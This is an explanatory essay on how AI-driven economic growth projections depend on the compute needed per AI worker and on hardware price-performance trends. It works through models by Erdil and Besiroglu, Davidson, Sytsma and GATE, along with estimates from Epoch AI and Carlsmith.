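# How sensitive AI growth projections are to compute per worker and hardware trends

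## How growth models turn computing power into workers

Some economists model artificial intelligence (AI) as a workforce. They divide the computing power available in an economy by the computing power needed to match one human worker, then add the resulting number of AI workers to the human labour force. An AI worker is a unit of measurement, equal to the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time person. The rest of the projection is fairly ordinary growth economics. This method makes forecasts of national income depend on two engineering quantities, the compute per worker and how fast chips improve.

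The method relies on computing power being able to grow much faster than population. A company can double its stock of AI chips in about a year, far faster than any country can double its population. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites OpenAI, whose compute spending rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If a shortage of labour limits output and AI can do the work that labour does, output could grow far faster than it does now.

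Comparisons of computers with brains are older than this literature. *GATE* (2025), a model from the same institute, cites as inspiration the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1976, and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 "biological anchors" report used such comparisons to forecast when developers could train human-level AI. The literature also draws on growth theory, where Robin Hanson put machine labour into a standard model in 2001. In his model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), output grows at 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence spreads, and afterwards at roughly the rate at which computing improves, which he put at 40 percent.

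Three later models develop this approach in detail. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extends Cotra's framework and simulates how long AI takes to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the RAND Corporation, compares growth up to 2045 under two assumptions: that AI only assists people, and that it can replace them. *GATE* adds an imaginary planner who decides each year how much of the economy's output to put into chips, research and ordinary capital. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses Davidson's model and GATE as benchmarks for its most extreme scenario.

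### From dollars to AI workers

Computing power comes in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (elementary sums on decimal numbers) that a chip does per second. Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. With these, the whole conversion fits in a line:

$$\text{AI workers} = \frac{\text{spending on installed hardware} \times \text{price-performance}}{\text{compute per worker}}$$

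Suppose companies have $100 billion of chips installed to run AI, each dollar bought $10^{10}$ FLOP/s, and one AI worker needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a common guess for the human brain. The chips then supply $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, enough for a million workers at $100,000 of hardware each. (Real chips do better. *GATE* puts Nvidia's H100 at about $30,000 for roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, before the costs of cooling, power and networking.) If a worker needs ten times the compute, the same chips support only 100,000 workers, and a tenfold gain in price-performance brings the number back to a million. For a given value of installed chips, the number of workers in the identity depends only on the ratio of compute per worker to FLOP/s per dollar, which is the hardware cost of one worker.

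Sytsma multiplies the stock of compute by a conversion factor, χ, which is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of compute can sustain. This factor is the reciprocal of compute per worker. *GATE* divides compute by compute per worker separately for each task, because harder tasks take more compute to run.

Installed hardware accumulates over years of purchases and depreciates, and each chip keeps the price-performance of the year it was bought. Better chips therefore raise the number of AI workers only as fast as companies install them, whereas better software improves every chip already running. A model can treat software gains as extra "effective compute" or as lower compute per worker, but doing both would count them twice. Some hardware is also used for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 these took up more than half of OpenAI's computing, and only about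 44 percent went to running models for users.

Epoch AI used two methods to convert OpenAI's computing power in 2025 into a number of workers. Dividing the compute OpenAI uses to run its models by the brain's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s gives around 100,000. Comparing the text its models process with the text a person processes in a working day, or with the text a model needs to finish a task of known length, gives about 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Both figures estimate how much work the hardware could do on tasks AI can already handle, not how many jobs AI could take over today, since current systems cannot do everything people do.

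### Labour as something to invest in

To get from workers to output, economists need a production function, a formula that links inputs to output. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as buildings and machines, $L$ is labour, and $A$ is technology, meaning everything that lets the same inputs produce more. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly output responds to capital. Sytsma uses 0.35. With that value, doubling the workforce alone raises output by 57 percent and doubling capital alone raises it by 27 percent. Doubling both doubles output.

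In an economy of humans, investment can add to capital ($K$) but hardly to labour ($L$). Each new round of machines is shared among the same number of people and adds less output than the last, so growth per person eventually depends on better technology ($A$). To model AI that can do all human work, Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, changes one term in the equation for output. $Y = A\,F(K, L)$ becomes $Y = A\,F(K, L + M)$, where $M$ stands for AI compute and robots. Investors can now buy both inputs. Doubling capital and the combined workforce doubles output, which leaves twice as much to reinvest. Labour has become what economists call accumulable, and growth can continue indefinitely even if technology doesn't improve.

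How fast it goes depends on what a worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu write the purchase of labour as an equation,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{s f Y}{\bar{c}} - \delta_L L$$

in which $s$ is the share of output that the economy saves, $f$ the part of those savings that goes to AI, $\bar{c}$ the cost of one AI worker and $\delta_L$ the rate at which the AI workforce wears out. Holding technology constant, they find that output grows by more than 30 percent a year if $\bar{c}$ is below $s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$. They put $\bar{c}$ at $15,000, which makes a saving rate of 20 percent enough.

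I would not lean on that last figure, and neither should a reader.

The $15,000 figure assumes a chip that costs $60,000, including electricity, and runs for three years. A dollar then buys about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP over the chip's life, so $15,000 pays for roughly one year of an AI worker. But the equation requires the price of adding a worker to the stock, which is two to three times higher. Using that price raises the saving rate needed to around 40 percent.

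Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result in a different way. Compute per person can keep accumulating, unlike human brains per person, so once human thinking stops being essential, growth could rise towards the pace at which compute accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. They assume that energy and other complements to chips keep up. They also note that this result requires AI to be only a good enough substitute for labour, not a perfect one. Sytsma deliberately makes the stronger assumption of perfect substitution, the plain sum $L + M$, to set an upper bound.

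AI workers can also raise $A$. In Sytsma's model, some of them join human researchers in producing ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. More output then funds more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if ideas get harder to find at the rate measured for the US economy, this loop makes growth accelerate as long as doubling every physical input raises output by more than about 60 percent. *GATE* holds $A$ constant and lets research improve only chips and algorithms, so the same number of AI workers can produce quite different growth there than in Sytsma's model.

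### Training an AI and running it

An AI worker requires computing both to train and to run. The training requirement is the total computing, in FLOP, used to create a system that can do a given share of human tasks. The runtime requirement is the computing power, in FLOP/s, that the finished system uses while it does one person's work. Developers can copy a trained model without training it again, so the training requirement doesn't grow with the number of workers, but each worker needs computing power for as long as it runs.

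The fleet in the example above, running at its full $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, performs about $3 \times 10^{28}$ operations in a year. If training human-level AI required $10^{30}$ FLOP, the fleet would need more than thirty years to finish. Until then, it could not run any of the million workers, however little compute each one needed. Once training is over, all the chips are free to run workers.

Developers can trade training compute against running compute, up to a point. A model that spends longer on a problem, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a larger model that answers at once. *GATE* assumes that one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra running compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. A system trained on $10^{30}$ FLOP and given a hundred times the usual running compute might perform like one trained on $10^{31}$ FLOP. This substitution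 stops working after a few orders of magnitude, and AI workers that depend on it are expensive to run.

Davidson's model and GATE include both the training requirement and the runtime requirement. Sytsma's model includes only the runtime requirement, represented by χ. In its scenario with autonomous AI, compute yields workers from the start, with no training threshold to meet first.

### Growth rates, levels and dates

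Projections of this kind report the growth rate of output, the level of output in a particular year (such as 2045), and the year in which AI can take over a given share of tasks. Headlines tend to mix up these three measures.

A one-time change can raise the level of output permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Suppose AI doubles output over five years and then adds nothing more. Annual growth is about 15 percentage points higher for those five years and then returns to its earlier rate, while output stays twice as high as it would otherwise have been. Averaged over twenty years, the same doubling adds 3.5 points a year. Economists call this a level effect, whereas a growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. Small lasting differences in growth also add up. After twenty years, an economy that grows at 5 percent a year is almost 50 percent larger than one that started at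 the same size and grew at 3 percent.

Projected automation dates depend on how the modeller defines automation. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each cognitive task by what people earned from it in 2020, and he distinguishes tasks that AI can "perform" from tasks that it could "automate". AI can perform a task if organisations could profitably use it for that task within a year. It could automate the task only if there is also enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Higher compute per worker can therefore delay automation without changing when AI can first perform a task, at least if training requirements do not change.

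In Davidson's growth model, a shortage of physical capital can hold back GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) even when AI labour is abundant. Building houses, for example, takes bricks and land as well as thought. Going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. An assumption about compute per worker could therefore change the number of AI workers tenfold and the date of full automation by a few years, but have little effect on eventual output.

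### How to read a sensitivity result

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results change when its inputs change. The simplest method is to set every input to a best guess and then vary one of them. This is easy to follow, but it only describes how the model behaves near those guesses. In the example with the training threshold, doubling price-performance raises output considerably once the AI is trained but not before, so its effect depends on the values of the other inputs.

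Modellers can instead vary all the inputs together in a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a value for each input at random from a stated range, run the model, and repeat this many times. Sytsma does this a thousand times, using Latin hypercube sampling to spread the draws evenly over the ranges. The median result can differ from the result with best-guess inputs. Davidson's best guesses give about five years from 20 to 100 percent automation, while the median of his Monte Carlo runs is about three years, partly because the simulation excludes impossible combinations of inputs.

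The ranking of inputs depends on the range the modeller gives each one. In the identity for AI workers, every term has the same proportional effect, so only the ranges make one input matter more than another. Suppose spending varies by a factor of 3, price-performance by a factor of 10 and compute per worker by a factor of 1,000, each drawn independently and evenly on a logarithmic scale. Compute per worker then accounts for 88 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the number of workers. If its range is narrowed to a factor of 10, its share falls to 45 percent, the same as that of price-performance. An input that the modeller holds fixed contributes nothing to the variance, however important it is in the world.

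## What a tenfold change in compute per worker does

Estimates of compute per worker are based either on the human brain or on AI systems in use today. The estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error would not surprise people who work on them.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith compared four methods of estimating this figure and consulted more than 30 experts. He gives most weight to estimates of the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what a brain can do. These range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from artificial systems that partly imitate the retina or visual cortex. Dividing the brain's energy budget by the physical minimum of energy per operation gives a rough upper bound. Carlsmith concludes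 that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed.

Carlsmith asked how much compute would be enough given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He also assumes that memory and data transfer never slow the computer down. A real AI worker could need more compute than he estimated because its software is worse than the brain's, or less because the brain is not the most efficient design. He adds that the experts he consulted plausibly leaned towards lower numbers.

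Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, settles on $10^{16}$, ten times Carlsmith's figure, with an error of at least a factor of ten either way. He says estimates in the literature range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ because researchers differ on what counts as an operation. Counting only signals that cross synapses gives the low end. Adding the processing inside a neuron before it fires, and then the slower chemical processes around it, raises the count by orders of magnitude.

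Estimates of compute per worker based on running models are lower than those based on the brain. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI share about $10^{25}$ operations a day, or roughly $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s each, about 60 times less than the usual brain figure. (Epoch AI puts the gap at 500-fold, but that doesn't follow from its own numbers.) A factor of three in the gap arises because Epoch AI counts an eight-hour day for each worker, while the brain in the comparison runs 24 hours a day.

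The estimate of 7 million workers is a compromise between two methods that count tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The first assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute and that each human token is worth one of the model's, which gives OpenAI 80 million workers. The second is based on the number of tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take a person an hour, and gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The upper end of the final 90 percent interval is 750 times the lower end.

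*Compute as People*, by the pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed, gives a rougher estimate of half an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip for each hour of expert labour. Epoch AI's figures, converted to the same unit, give about 0.2 hours. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rely on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the blogger infers the amount of computing from what companies charge for it.

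| Estimate | Method | Compute per worker, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Mainly the brain's mechanisms | $10^{15}$ (plausibly $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$) |
| Sharma | Reading of earlier brain estimates | $10^{16}$ ($10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$) |
| Epoch AI | Tokens per working day | about $2 \times 10^{13}$, averaged over 24 hours |
| caseymilkweed | Price of an hour's work | about $5 \times 10^{14}$, at the chip's full speed |

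The last two figures in the right-hand column are converted from those each author reports. They also cover only tasks that models can already do. If AI fails at a task however long it runs, compute per worker has no finite value for that task. The brain estimates avoid this problem by assuming software that doesn't exist yet.

### A delay in time

Suppose that the compute available to run AI doubles every $T$ years, starting from $C_0$, and that each worker needs $c$. After $t$ years the number of AI workers is

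$$N(t) = \frac{C_0\,2^{t/T}}{c}$$

If $c$ is ten times larger, the economy needs ten times as much compute to reach the same $N$. That takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ more doublings, which is a delay of $3.3\,T$ years, whether $N$ is a million workers or a billion.

The delays in this table are calculated from the growth rates. Those rates come from the sources in the last column, except for two round numbers that fill out the range.

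| What grows | Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold need | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, if hardware prices fall 15 percent a year | 4.3 years | 14 years | Illustration |
| Computing per dollar, at a 2.5-year doubling | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Computing per dollar, at 1.5 times a year | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | Genewein and colleagues |
| Compute, at a 10-month doubling | 10 months | 2.8 years | Illustration |
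| Work done per dollar of compute, at 4 times a year | 6 months | 1.7 years | Genewein and colleagues |
| Effective compute, at 10 times a year | 3.6 months | 1 year | Genewein and colleagues |

The three slowest rates cover only chips, with spending on them held constant. The fastest is from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Even without growth in investment, they expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

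The fourfold and tenfold rates already include better software, so a modeller who uses either has to hold compute per worker fixed.

The blogger estimated that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers. The post expected costs to fall tenfold a year, so that capacity would grow from about 1 percent of that workforce in 2025 to all of it in 2027. If an hour of labour needs ten times more compute than the post assumed, capacity would reach that level in 2028 instead. If computing per dollar doubled only every 2.5 years and nothing else improved, it would get there in about 2042 under the post's compute assumption and about 2050 with the tenfold higher requirement. None of these dates allows for the time it may take to build AI that can do the work.

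The delay depends on how fast compute grows after the original date. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year for three years, then investment and software stall and only chips improve, by a factor of 1.5 a year. A workforce due at the end of the first year arrives one year late if it needs ten times the compute. One due at the end of the third year arrives almost six years late, because the factor of ten has to come from chips alone.

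Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ covers four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings. Moving from one end to the other changes the date by 33 years if compute doubles every 2.5 years, but by only four years if it grows tenfold a year. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters much less in a forecast that assumes fast growth in compute.

The rule covers only running AI. If the training requirement stays the same, a higher compute per worker does not lengthen the wait for training. But Carlsmith points out that training a system involves running it many times, so an AI that takes more compute to run will usually take more to train as well. The total delay can then exceed $3.3\,T$.

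At any given date, the output lost by having a tenth as many AI workers depends on how many there are. In an economy with 165 million human workers, about the size of the US labour force, having 10 million AI workers instead of 1 million raises output by 3.5 percent. Having 10 billion instead of 1 billion makes output about four times as high. Both figures hold capital constant and raise labour to the power 0.65, which follows from the capital exponent in Sytsma's model. A tenfold error in the number of AI workers therefore barely changes projected output while they are few, and has its full effect once they outnumber people.

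### A change in the growth rate

So far compute has grown independently of the rest of the economy. If AI workers produce output that pays for more AI workers, their cost affects how fast compute grows. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for economic growth above 30 percent a year shows how large this effect is. They call such growth "explosive" because it is about ten times faster than growth in rich countries today.

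Their production function is $Y = A L^{0.7} K^{0.3}$, so 0.7 is the exponent on labour. As before, $s$ is the saving rate, $f$ the part of savings spent on AI and $\bar{c}$ the cost of one AI worker. The remaining savings go into ordinary capital. Leave depreciation aside for now. After a while, purchased labour so far exceeds human labour that the ratio of the two stocks equals the ratio in which the economy buys them:

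$$\frac{L}{K} = \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\bar{c}}$$

Capital grows at the rate $s(1-f)\,Y/K$, and output per unit of capital is $Y/K = A\,(L/K)^{0.7}$. With the ratio of labour to capital constant, output grows as fast as capital does. Substituting the ratio gives

$$g = s\,A\,f^{0.7}(1-f)^{0.3}\,\bar{c}^{-0.7}$$

Growth is fastest at $f = 0.7$, where the two powers of $f$ and $1-f$ multiply to 0.54. Erdil and Besiroglu obtain $A \approx 2{,}337$ from US figures for 2019: output of \$20 trillion, a capital stock of \$70 trillion and 180 million workers. The growth rate is then

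$$g \approx 1262\, s\, \bar{c}^{-0.7}$$

Setting $g$ to at least 0.3 and solving for the cost gives their condition, $\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$.

A tenfold rise in cost therefore cuts growth by a factor of $10^{0.7}$, or about five. The same savings buy a tenth as many workers for each dollar of capital, so a dollar of capital produces a fifth as much output, leaving a fifth as much to reinvest. Growth falls by less than a factor of ten because buildings and machines are no more expensive than before. If the exponent on labour were 0.65, growth would fall by a factor of 4.5.

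| Cost of one AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30 percent growth | The same, if both stocks lose 30 percent a year | Growth before depreciation at a saving rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,500 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 150 percent |
| \$15,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 30 percent |
| \$150,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6 percent |

A saving rate of 1 means that nobody consumes anything, and a rate of 2 is impossible. So if an AI worker costs \$150,000, the economy in this model cannot reach 30 percent growth in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise write that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if each worker needs $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, the figure Sharma treats as central.

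Depreciation matters more than the headline result suggests. At a saving rate of 0.2 and a cost of \$150,000, growth before depreciation is 6 percent. If chips and machines lose 30 percent of their value each year, the formula gives a negative growth rate, so AI workers wear out faster than savings can replace them. Output would not collapse, because human workers would remain, but the formula would no longer describe the economy.

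Even the \$15,000 case is close to the limit for explosive growth, because the price of adding a worker to the stock is two to three times higher. Using that price and 30 percent depreciation in the formula raises the required saving rate to between 65 and 86 percent. At 2023 chip prices and $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, explosive growth in the model therefore requires a saving rate far above that of any real economy. A tenfold fall in cost lowers the required rate to between 13 and 17 percent, which is ordinary.

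Some evidence suggests that running costs are already lower on the tasks AI can do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 does an hour's worth of debugging for \$1 to \$10. That comes to \$2,000 to \$20,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, a range that happens to include Erdil and Besiroglu's guess based on the brain. But these are rental prices for software tasks, so they are weak evidence of the cost of AI that could replace a whole worker.

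The condition also assumes that technology does not improve, that hardware prices stay the same however much AI companies buy, that AI can do every kind of work (a later section covers tasks it cannot do), and that investment takes effect at once. Erdil and Besiroglu show that investment delays of a few years would cut growth to roughly 60 percent of what the formula gives, a small correction compared with a factor of five.

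They also leave out the cost of robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost on the order of \$100,000 when they wrote. If every AI worker came with one, the cost per worker would be \$115,000, and the economy would have to save 83 percent of its output even without depreciation. Cutting compute per worker tenfold would then lower the total cost by only 12 percent and raise growth by only about a tenth, so the fivefold rule applies only to work that needs nothing but computing.

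Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the high costs will fall. Hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, so if AI that can replace workers is 10 to 20 years away, chips could be one or two orders of magnitude cheaper when it arrives. They add that software may keep improving after it matches the brain, and that companies can copy their best AI workers, which they cannot do with people.

This turns a lower growth rate back into a delay. A worker who costs \$150,000 now will cost \$15,000 in 8.3 years if the trend continues. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the original result less striking, because in that result growth became explosive without any progress in hardware. The reply also depends on when capable AI arrives. If it arrives soon, hardware will have had little time to get cheaper, and a tenfold error in compute per worker will reduce growth in the early years by the full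 factor of five.

### Prices per token and per task

Both calculations treat compute per worker as a number that stays the same unless the modeller changes it. For AI systems in use, it is a product:

$$\text{compute per worker} = \text{FLOP per token} \times \text{tokens per second of human work replaced}$$

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying these and dividing by 3,600 seconds gives between $3 \times 10^{12}$ and $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. A model that uses ten times as many reasoning tokens before answering needs ten times the compute per worker, even if the compute per token stays the same. Falling prices per token are therefore poor evidence about the cost of a worker. The price of a completed task is better evidence because it reflects the number of tokens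 used.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and software engineering tests fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its level a year earlier. Across all models the decline was slower by almost a factor of two, and the software engineering result is based on only 19 models.

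Part of this fall comes from thinner profit margins and cheaper chips, neither of which changes compute per worker. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues look only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a mark-up. They then divide by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain, threefold a year, comes from better algorithms. This is the closest thing in the literature to a measured trend in compute per worker on a fixed task. At that rate, compute per worker falls tenfold in about two years.

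The average combines very different rates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

Prices per token for models of equal capability show a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found a fall of about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. By comparison, a fall to a fifth or a tenth is a decline of 80 to 90 percent. The average list price per token of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, while the models became much better.

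Some of the difference arises because Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu averages over the whole market. But even in Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above a capability threshold fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the threshold. The studies also cover different periods. Zhu's index fell in 2025, mostly in the months when new models appeared, and showed no clear movement from January to July 2026.

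Zhu also tried to build an index per completed task, which would be more useful here, but all the estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. The data on tokens per task came from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the study. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data include too few of the same models to test that estimate.

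These declines are all for work of fixed difficulty, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent around \$3,000 per task to run its o3 model at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

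Genewein and colleagues raise the same possibility for the next decade. Much useful work may need larger models that use far more compute, especially where AI systems compete, as in cyber-defence, and this could offset the savings from efficiency. Compute per worker would then fall quickly on each task once AI had learned to do it, and start high again on the next one. A projection that uses a single fixed figure from easy tasks will therefore have too many AI workers when AI first takes on harder ones. If the figure comes from the frontier, the projection will have too few on tasks AI learned to do a few years before.

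## What a faster or slower hardware trend does

Price-performance changes every year, so a projection to 2045 needs a rate of improvement as well as a starting value. Published estimates of that rate range from about 15 to 50 percent a year.

### How fast computing gets cheaper

Researchers usually divide a chip's peak speed, taken from the manufacturer's specifications, by its inflation-adjusted purchase price, then fit a trend across chips from different years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) tracks this ratio for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. It counts operations on 32-bit numbers and leaves out running costs such as electricity.

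The slowest estimates come from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. According to its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), computing per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but the recent rate was only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Growth had also changed earlier, rising from less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80 percent after 1980, according to the economist William Nordhaus, whose work AI Impacts summarises. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* estimates that the price of 32-bit computing on the cheapest GPUs falls by about 17 percent a year.

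In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. They considered 2.5 years the most reliable estimate and thought anything below two years or above three was implausible. Epoch AI's newest estimate is 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval from 1.4 to 2.3.

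| Source | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Recent trend, 32-bit speed or benchmark scores | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 15 to 26 percent |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 3.7 years | 20 percent |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 33 percent |
| Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) | Machine-learning chips, 2010 to 2023, 32-bit | 2.1 years | 39 percent |
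| Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* | Epoch AI's estimate of October 2024 | 2.6 years | 30 percent |
| Epoch AI, newest series | AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending | 1.7 years | 49 percent |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) also gives a doubling time of about two years, but the figure comes from Epoch AI's work, so it is not independent confirmation.

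Number formats account for some of the disagreement. AI models tolerate low precision, and chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. Epoch AI found that, on average, 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits ran about eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. A series that counts only 32-bit operations misses this gain. Epoch AI lists Bergal's 2019 estimates that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu distrusted the fastest of these estimates because it came from nine data points.

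The newest series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no better, so shorter formats cannot explain much of the 49 percent. The series also measures what the average dollar bought, which depends on which chips buyers chose. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the H100's price-performance rose by only a quarter. Most of the remaining gain came when buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Overall price-performance grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that.

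Three years of data with one change of hardware generation is a weak basis for a 20-year forecast, but a longer comparison gives about the same annual rate. Nvidia's GB300, which came into use in 2025, delivers 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an increase of about 49 percent a year.

Estimates also differ in which chips they include. AI developers have been moving towards the best hardware, so price-performance improves faster for the chips they use than for chips in general. This is why Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred a doubling time of 2.5 years to the faster figure for machine-learning GPUs.

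The measured hardware trend also depends on whose price is used. The newest series prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes a high profit margin, and Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much computing as the average dollar. For chips that customers could only rent, the 2023 study used Google's cloud price and assumed a 40 percent margin. Another Epoch AI series adds each chip's share of the server cost. If Nvidia cut its margin, the series that use its selling prices would show faster hardware progress even if no chip had improved.

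These figures can't show whether the 2026 memory shortage has raised prices, because the newest series ends in December 2025. That series also gives almost every chip a single price for as long as it is sold, so it would miss a temporary surge. A 30 percent increase in chip prices would undo about eight months of progress at 49 percent a year, after which the trend could resume.

Slow progress in memory would be a more lasting problem. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves to and from memory) of machine-learning chips doubled only about every four years, while their speed doubled every 2.3 years. If data arrives too slowly, the chip cannot reach its peak speed, and the cost of running an AI worker falls more slowly than the headline trend suggests.

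### An error that grows with time

If price-performance doubles every $T$ years, it is $2^{t/T}$ times as high after $t$ years. Over two decades, small differences in $T$ lead to large differences in price-performance.

| Trend | Doubling time | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall 15 percent a year | 4.3 years | 5x | 26x |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 16x | 256x |
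| Doubling every 2 years | 2 years | 32x | 1,024x |
| Growth of 49 percent a year | 1.7 years | 54x | 2,900x |

A tenfold error in compute per worker, by contrast, changes the number of AI workers tenfold in the first year and tenfold in the twentieth. To find when a slower trend does as much damage, call the two doubling times $T_1$ and $T_2$, with $T_1$ the shorter. The slower trend has cost a factor of ten after

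$$t = \frac{\log_2 10}{1/T_1 - 1/T_2}$$

years. For the trends in the table, this gives:

| Slower trend | Faster trend | Years until the gap is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall 15 percent a year | 49 percent a year | 10 |
| Prices fall 15 percent a year | Doubling every 2 years | 12.5 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 49 percent a year | 19 |
| Prices fall 15 percent a year | Doubling every 2.5 years | 20 |
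| Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 2 years | 33 |

The fourth row matters for the RAND study because Sytsma assumes that prices fall by a constant 15 percent a year and projects about 20 years ahead. If he had assumed that compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, each dollar of new chips would support ten times as many AI workers by the end of the projection, but only 1.8 times as many after five years.

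Compute per worker is still the larger uncertainty over most horizons. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's compute covers a factor of 10,000. The fastest and slowest hardware trends in the table differ by a factor of about 110 after 20 years, and would take 39 years to differ by a factor of 10,000.

If spending stays constant, needing ten times the compute per worker delays every date by the time compute per dollar takes to double 3.3 times, while a slower hardware trend lengthens each wait in proportion. If prices fall 15 percent a year instead of halving every 2.5 years, every wait is 1.7 times as long, so a workforce due in 5 years takes 8.5 years and one due in 20 takes 34.

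### Why the trend matters little at first

Spending on AI chips has grown faster than the computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about \$3.8 billion for the first quarter of 2023 and \$60 billion for the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold rise. Over the same period, computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in computing power sold.

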